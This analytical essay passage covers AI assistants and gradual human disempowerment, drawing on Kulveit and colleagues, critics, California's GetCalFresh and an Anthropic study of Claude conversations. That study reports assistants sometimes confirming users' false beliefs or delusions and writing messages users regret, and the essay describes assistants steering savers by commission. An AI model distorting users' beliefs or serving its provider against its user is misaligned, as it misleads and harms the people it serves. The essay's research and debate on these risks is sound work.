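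Banning commissions would be simpler, because payments between companies leave records. Britain banned them for investment advice at the end of 2012. Advisers began charging clients directly, and many people with modest savings decided that advice was no longer worth the price. A ban for assistants could have the same result unless a loyal assistant is very cheap to run or someone else pays for it. Even then, the assistant would serve only its own user, which may not be enough for society as a whole.

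## From weaker institutions to gradual disempowerment

A loyal assistant could move the saver's $12,000 to the best account and still add to a larger problem if banks, companies and public offices respond less to people once software acts for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and citizens. If AI takes over those roles, people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tries to seize it.

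### The argument step by step

The case rests on six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
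4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

People influence institutions by voting, and also by being needed. An employer who treats staff badly loses them, and a government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that the soldiers might refuse. This second kind of influence is harder to recognise than voting because no society has yet been without it.

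Most people live on wages. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, and companies gain less from pleasing ordinary households. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may even get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

A state funded by taxes on AI companies could come to resemble a rentier state, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Rulers of rentier states have less reason to keep citizens educated or content. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and automating their jobs would remove that possibility. AI systems might also draft and interpret so much law that few people could understand the rules they live under without an AI system to explain them.

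In the past, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out, because it took living, working people to pass them on. AI systems can write and spread stories, news and arguments without depending on people in this way.

People normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters get the state to regulate companies. But a government that depends on AI companies for revenue has less reason to restrain them, and voters who get their news from AI systems may not press it to do so.

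The weakest part of this argument is how heavily it relies on the idea that people keep control of institutions because institutions need them. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Deliberate control, such as voting, can evidently last without economic need, at least for a while and in countries with strong institutions. But both examples come from societies that still relied on most adults to work, so they don't show what would happen if that stopped.

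### Where the power could go

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe AI replacing people inside institutions, as staff and decision-makers. An assistant replaces people in their dealings with institutions. That could weaken people's influence even while they still have jobs and money, because companies learn what people want largely from what they buy, and an assistant's purchases also reflect its own quirks. A manufacturer selling to the agents in the mock shop described earlier would have had good reason to seek the "Overall Pick" label, whatever its customers thought of the product.

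When a bank loses power because of assistants, that power can end up in different places:

| Where the power goes | What happens to the saver | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| To the assistant's provider | The provider ranks banks by commission, and she gets 3% | The provider's managers, regulators and courts |
| To users | Her assistant finds 4%, and her old bank has to match it to keep her | She can |
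| To AI systems whose choices nobody reviews | One AI system picks her account, others set the banks' rates in response, and nobody at any of the companies knows why she got what she got | In practice, perhaps nobody |

A transfer of control from banks to a provider changes the managers, but people remain in charge. A transfer to users gives people more control, as Yu'e Bao did for Chinese savers. Only a transfer to unreviewed AI systems is disempowerment in the sense Kulveit and colleagues intend.

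*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to their paper, doubts that events would get that far if AI systems do what their owners want. Even if wages disappeared, humans would own the capital and collect the income from it. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and the group would be small enough to strike a deal. On this view, power would likely become highly concentrated among some humans. The post considers the disempowerment of everyone despite well-behaved AI about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

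That number is a guess, but the distinction is useful for assistants, where the first to gain power would be a company with owners and a board. It may make little difference to someone living on food benefits whether the power she lost is held by a few executives or by no humans at all, but the remedy depends on it, because competition law and elections can constrain executives.

A provider's gain could still become a loss for people in general. No staff could review all the recommendations an assistant gives to a billion users, so a provider would let software tune them towards something measurable, such as revenue or repeat use. Banks would then let their own software set rates and write product descriptions to suit the assistants. The terms people got would result from programs adapting to each other, much as in Affonso's simulated marketplace. Managers could overrule the programs, but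 only if they noticed a reason to.

### What the last step would need

One route that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes is accumulated delegation, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence and having no realistic way of getting it back. Applied to assistants, this suggests four conditions.

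Weaker institutions would lead to gradual disempowerment only if people let assistants decide what they should want, as well as carry out their requests. A saver who asks her assistant for the highest insured rate with instant access can check whether it did what she asked. If she tells it to do whatever is best with her money, it also decides how much risk she should take and whether she should care what the bank lends to. Banks can then no longer learn anything about her from her choice of bank.

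They would also have to lose the ability to act without an assistant, which could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an office runs a telephone line that costs $1 million a year, mostly in fixed costs, and takes 100,000 calls, so each call costs $10. If 95% of callers switch to assistants, the remaining 5,000 calls cost up to $200 each, and a manager who needs to save money will consider closing the line first. Once it has closed, someone who distrusts her assistant can no longer call the office instead.

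For weaker institutions to lead to gradual disempowerment, there would have to be few assistant providers. When there are many, a user who dislikes how one assistant treats her can switch to another, and outsiders can compare the assistants. The number of brands matters less than the number of underlying models, because twenty assistants built on one model could share its mistakes.

Finally, public bodies might be unable to intervene. A regulator with legal powers still needs staff who can work out what an assistant is doing. If those staff rely on the assistant developer's AI to read the evidence, the regulator can do little with its powers in practice.

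People would lose influence by handing over their preferences. They could regain it unless the other three conditions all held, and in late 2026 none of them does. People can still open a bank account or claim a benefit themselves, they can choose among several capable assistants, and courts and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are actively involved.

### A benefits office that hears only from assistants

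Public offices are a hard test for the theory because they never needed people as customers. A benefits agency, for example, earns nothing from its applicants and can't lose them to a competitor. It stays responsive mostly through deliberate checks: appeals, complaints, elections, and staff who see what goes wrong.

California has already let an outside organisation take over much of this interface. In 2014, applying for food benefits online meant working through one of three systems, depending on the county, with more than 100 screens. Code for America, a non-profit that builds software for public services, launched a simpler website called GetCalFresh that passed applications to the counties. Code for America's *Simplifying California's Online Application for Food Benefits* reports that more than 70% of the state's online applications came through it between 2019 and 2025. The share of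 eligible people who received the benefit rose from 66% in 2014 to 81% in 2022. The website doesn't account for all of that increase, since the pandemic also drove many people to apply, but it clearly didn't cut people off from the office.

The office could even learn more than before if the intermediary passes on what it sees. In Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder*, Brian Kaiser, an official at the state's social services department, describes watching the GetCalFresh team find where applicants gave up, discuss changes with counties and quickly try them out. Code for America shared what it saw because it was the state's partner and existed to improve the service, reasons that an assistant's provider doesn't have.

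Now suppose every applicant applies through an assistant she chose herself. The office can still count applications, approve or refuse them, and measure how long each takes. But it may no longer find out which questions confuse people, and it never learns about people whose assistants advised them not to apply.

Some of that advice will be wrong. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official sources. Many answers were correct, but quality varied significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The models tested included Claude 4.5 Haiku and ChatGPT-4o. Today's models are better, but even a rare mistake can affect many people when an assistant repeats it. Suppose 500,000 eligible people are divided equally among five assistants, and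 one assistant gets the rule on irregular working hours wrong and discourages a tenth of its users from applying. The office loses 10,000 applications, but if it records which assistant sent each one, it can see that one is sending fewer than the others. If everyone uses the faulty assistant, the office loses 50,000 applications and has no other assistant to compare it with.

An assistant can also hide a problem by giving correct advice in private. Before 2019, Californians who received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for older and disabled people with very little money, couldn't get the state's food benefits. Francesca Costa Méndez, who now works for Code for America, was then doing outreach for a food bank and had to tell people living on less than $1,000 a month that the rules excluded them. She credits the state with listening to such people, holding focus groups and pushing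 for a change that made about a million more people eligible. If people had gotten the same answer from an assistant, food bank workers wouldn't have had to give it repeatedly, and might not have become upset enough to campaign for a change.

A person still has a legal right to appeal if she is refused a benefit, but she can't use that right if she never applied. If her assistant misled her, an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies) may have no authority over it, because it belongs to a private company that she chose. She can complain to the company, but it doesn't pay the benefit and didn't write its rules.

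AI assistants make it easier for people to complain about an institution. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it clearer. Ireland's ombudsman is more wary. Its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* accepts that the tools can organise someone's thoughts, but asks above all for a simple description of what happened, in the person's own words. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, an article by the law firm CMS, reports that British schools have received long complaints that confidently misstate the law. It adds that public services in many sectors are receiving more submissions written with AI.

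A complaint used to take an evening to write, so an official could assume that whoever sent one cared a good deal. That assumption was always unfair to people who couldn't write well. But if AI can now turn a mild grumble into four pages of legal argument, the office can learn much less from the number and tone of complaints. *Generative complaints*, a paper on British complaint bodies, suggests that AI may in time help them handle the extra work, but raises serious doubts about accuracy and public acceptance. One AI system would then summarise for the office what another had written for the complainant. If the office also let software draft the reply, a complaint could be handled from start to finish without any official reading it.

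### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers can partly measure whether people are already delegating their preferences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic at the time, and two of their co-authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

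They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when that isn't her own view. Or she might know what she thinks but, being short of time, ask the assistant to draft her comment to the authorities and send one that doesn't express her view.

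A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measures the potential for such distortion in a conversation. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. An example would be Claude confirming someone's delusion about a government plot. The study also found signs that harm had occurred to beliefs, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations, and to actions, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written, in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

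The averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. When people handed over actions, they most often wanted scripts for personal messages, but work and money also came up frequently.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that people had come to believe something false, apparently because they hadn't noticed the error. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs that people had acted against their own values, apparently because they had noticed the bad results.

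This could affect how companies train assistants, since many use a preference model, a program that scores possible answers by what people tend to prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, in which Claude would take over people's judgement. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

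Among conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

The severity ratings also call for some caution. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are only one level apart. The study covers a single company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track whether someone hands over a little more to the assistant each month.

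The study has a deeper limitation as evidence about institutions, because its definition concerns what happens to one person. Even losing a skill doesn't count unless the skill was essential to that person's judgement. A woman whose assistant correctly files her benefits claim counts as fully empowered, even if the office learns nothing from her and closes its telephone line. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their figures show that some people already let an assistant decide what to believe or do in private matters, but not whether banks or public offices are becoming less responsive. Nobody seems to have measured that.

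### An assistant for everyone

If people lose influence because institutions have better AI than they do, it could help to give everyone an assistant that is on their side, such as the agent advocates described in the previous section. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit argues that they would help only at the margin.

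States and companies will have AI too, and can pay for more of it than individuals can. As an illustration, Kulveit imagines that individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states hold 20% each. If assistants make individuals twice as effective, while AI makes companies and states ten times as effective, the individuals' 60 units of agency become 120, and the 20 held by companies and the 20 held by states each become 200. The individuals' share falls to 23%, even though everyone can do more than before.

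Large companies have always been able to hire better lawyers, but Kulveit argues that people used to do the company's thinking, so a clever person with a good case faced another person and could outsmart them. A cheap assistant facing a far more powerful corporate system may not have that chance. Companies can also design their AI systems to share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal assistants each pursue something different. Kulveit concludes that people would also need institutions that protect their influence, including "something like a state" committed to empowering its citizens.

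Readers of the post disagreed on several points. One had proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules, like an enormous parliament. Another thought that AI representatives with shared values would coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies wouldn't keep that advantage.

Unequal ability probably matters more in some tasks than in others. The saver needs only a modest assistant to find out that 4% is more than 3%, and a bank can't dispute that however much computing power it has. In a disputed insurance claim or a benefits appeal, the stronger side can find precedents and weaknesses that the weaker side misses. Giving everyone an assistant would therefore protect people better when they are shopping than when they are pursuing a claim.

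An assistant that helps one person may also reduce other people's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help one person while a bystander pursued her own goals. They measured each person's influence by how much information her actions carried about where things ended up. A bystander's actions carry two bits if each of her four possible moves leads to a different place, and none if a box leaves her with the same result whatever she does. Depending on the setup, helping the user reduced the bystander's influence in 27–96% of the grids. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm, and the results depended heavily on the goal the researchers trained it to pursue. Unlike real people, the simulated bystanders never adapted, and moving boxes around a grid is very different from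 dealing with a public office.

Suppose a benefits office releases 50 interview slots each morning for 200 applicants. The first applicants to use assistants get every slot within a second, and anyone who telephones gets nothing. Once all 200 have equally fast assistants, each has a one in four chance, the same as if nobody had an assistant. Only hiring more interviewers would improve those odds, and no assistant can make that budget decision for its user.

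### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička points out that both scenarios include almost no feedback in the other direction. People are passive in these accounts, though new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023.

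Jedlička adds that the effects will vary. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and relations between companies and the state, so AI will spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. Some people also become attached to AI systems, while others push back as soon as they feel that something is limiting their freedom. The future should therefore branch, with some paths leading to disempowerment and others to regulation or open conflict.

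This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nothing interrupts the trend, and the history of assistants so far supports it. Amazon blocked Muse, banks warned their customers, and India's payment operator tried to cap the largest apps. Much of this resistance comes from institutions protecting their own income, but it still slows assistants down.

The historical examples offer only limited reassurance. Screenwriters could strike effectively because studios needed them, while the machine-breakers, whom employers could replace, lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need for people. Resistance also requires a grievance that people can see. A weaver knew which loom had taken his work, but a saver who gets 3% interest instead of 4% after a pleasant conversation with an AI assistant never learns of the loss.

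Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a revolt the authorities suppress can strengthen the existing order. The critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but it does not show that people would react in time.

### Governments that took control back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of why people can't deal with the problem as it emerges. Unlike a sudden takeover, a slow loss of influence gives people years to study the problem and better AI to study it with. Governments have reversed interface capture before, at least in part. China brought its payment apps' clearing, balances and lending under control after hundreds of millions of people had come to depend on the apps.

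California went further and took back the interface. The state built its own portal, BenefitsCal, which covers several benefits. LSNC's *GetCalFresh sunset*, a notice from a legal aid organisation, records that GetCalFresh would stop sending applications after 30 September 2025. The old website now explains the programme and answers questions by live chat, while counties handle applications through BenefitsCal, according to Code for America's *About GetCalFresh*. Kaiser expected the GetCalFresh team's speed in testing small fixes to be among the hardest things for the state to replace.

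These cases show that a government can act late and still succeed, but they are weaker evidence that it will act for the public. China's rules gave regulators more control over the apps, which doesn't necessarily give users more say. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, it also matters that both governments still depended on their people's work and taxes, and a state funded mainly by AI companies might not bother to act. A government may also come to rely on the companies it would have to restrain. At the end of January 2026, the British government announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic to build assistants for public services. This gives the government its own interface with the public, but one developed with companies whose assistants people might otherwise use.

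Waiting also works only while someone can see the problem. A bank would notice a fall in deposits within weeks, but a benefits office whose applications arrive complete and on time might take years to notice who had stopped applying. The office would have less information than California did. Kaiser says the state always wanted its own single system and used GetCalFresh in the meantime, under a contract that let officials see what the website's team was learning. An office has no such contract with an assistant that an applicant brings herself.
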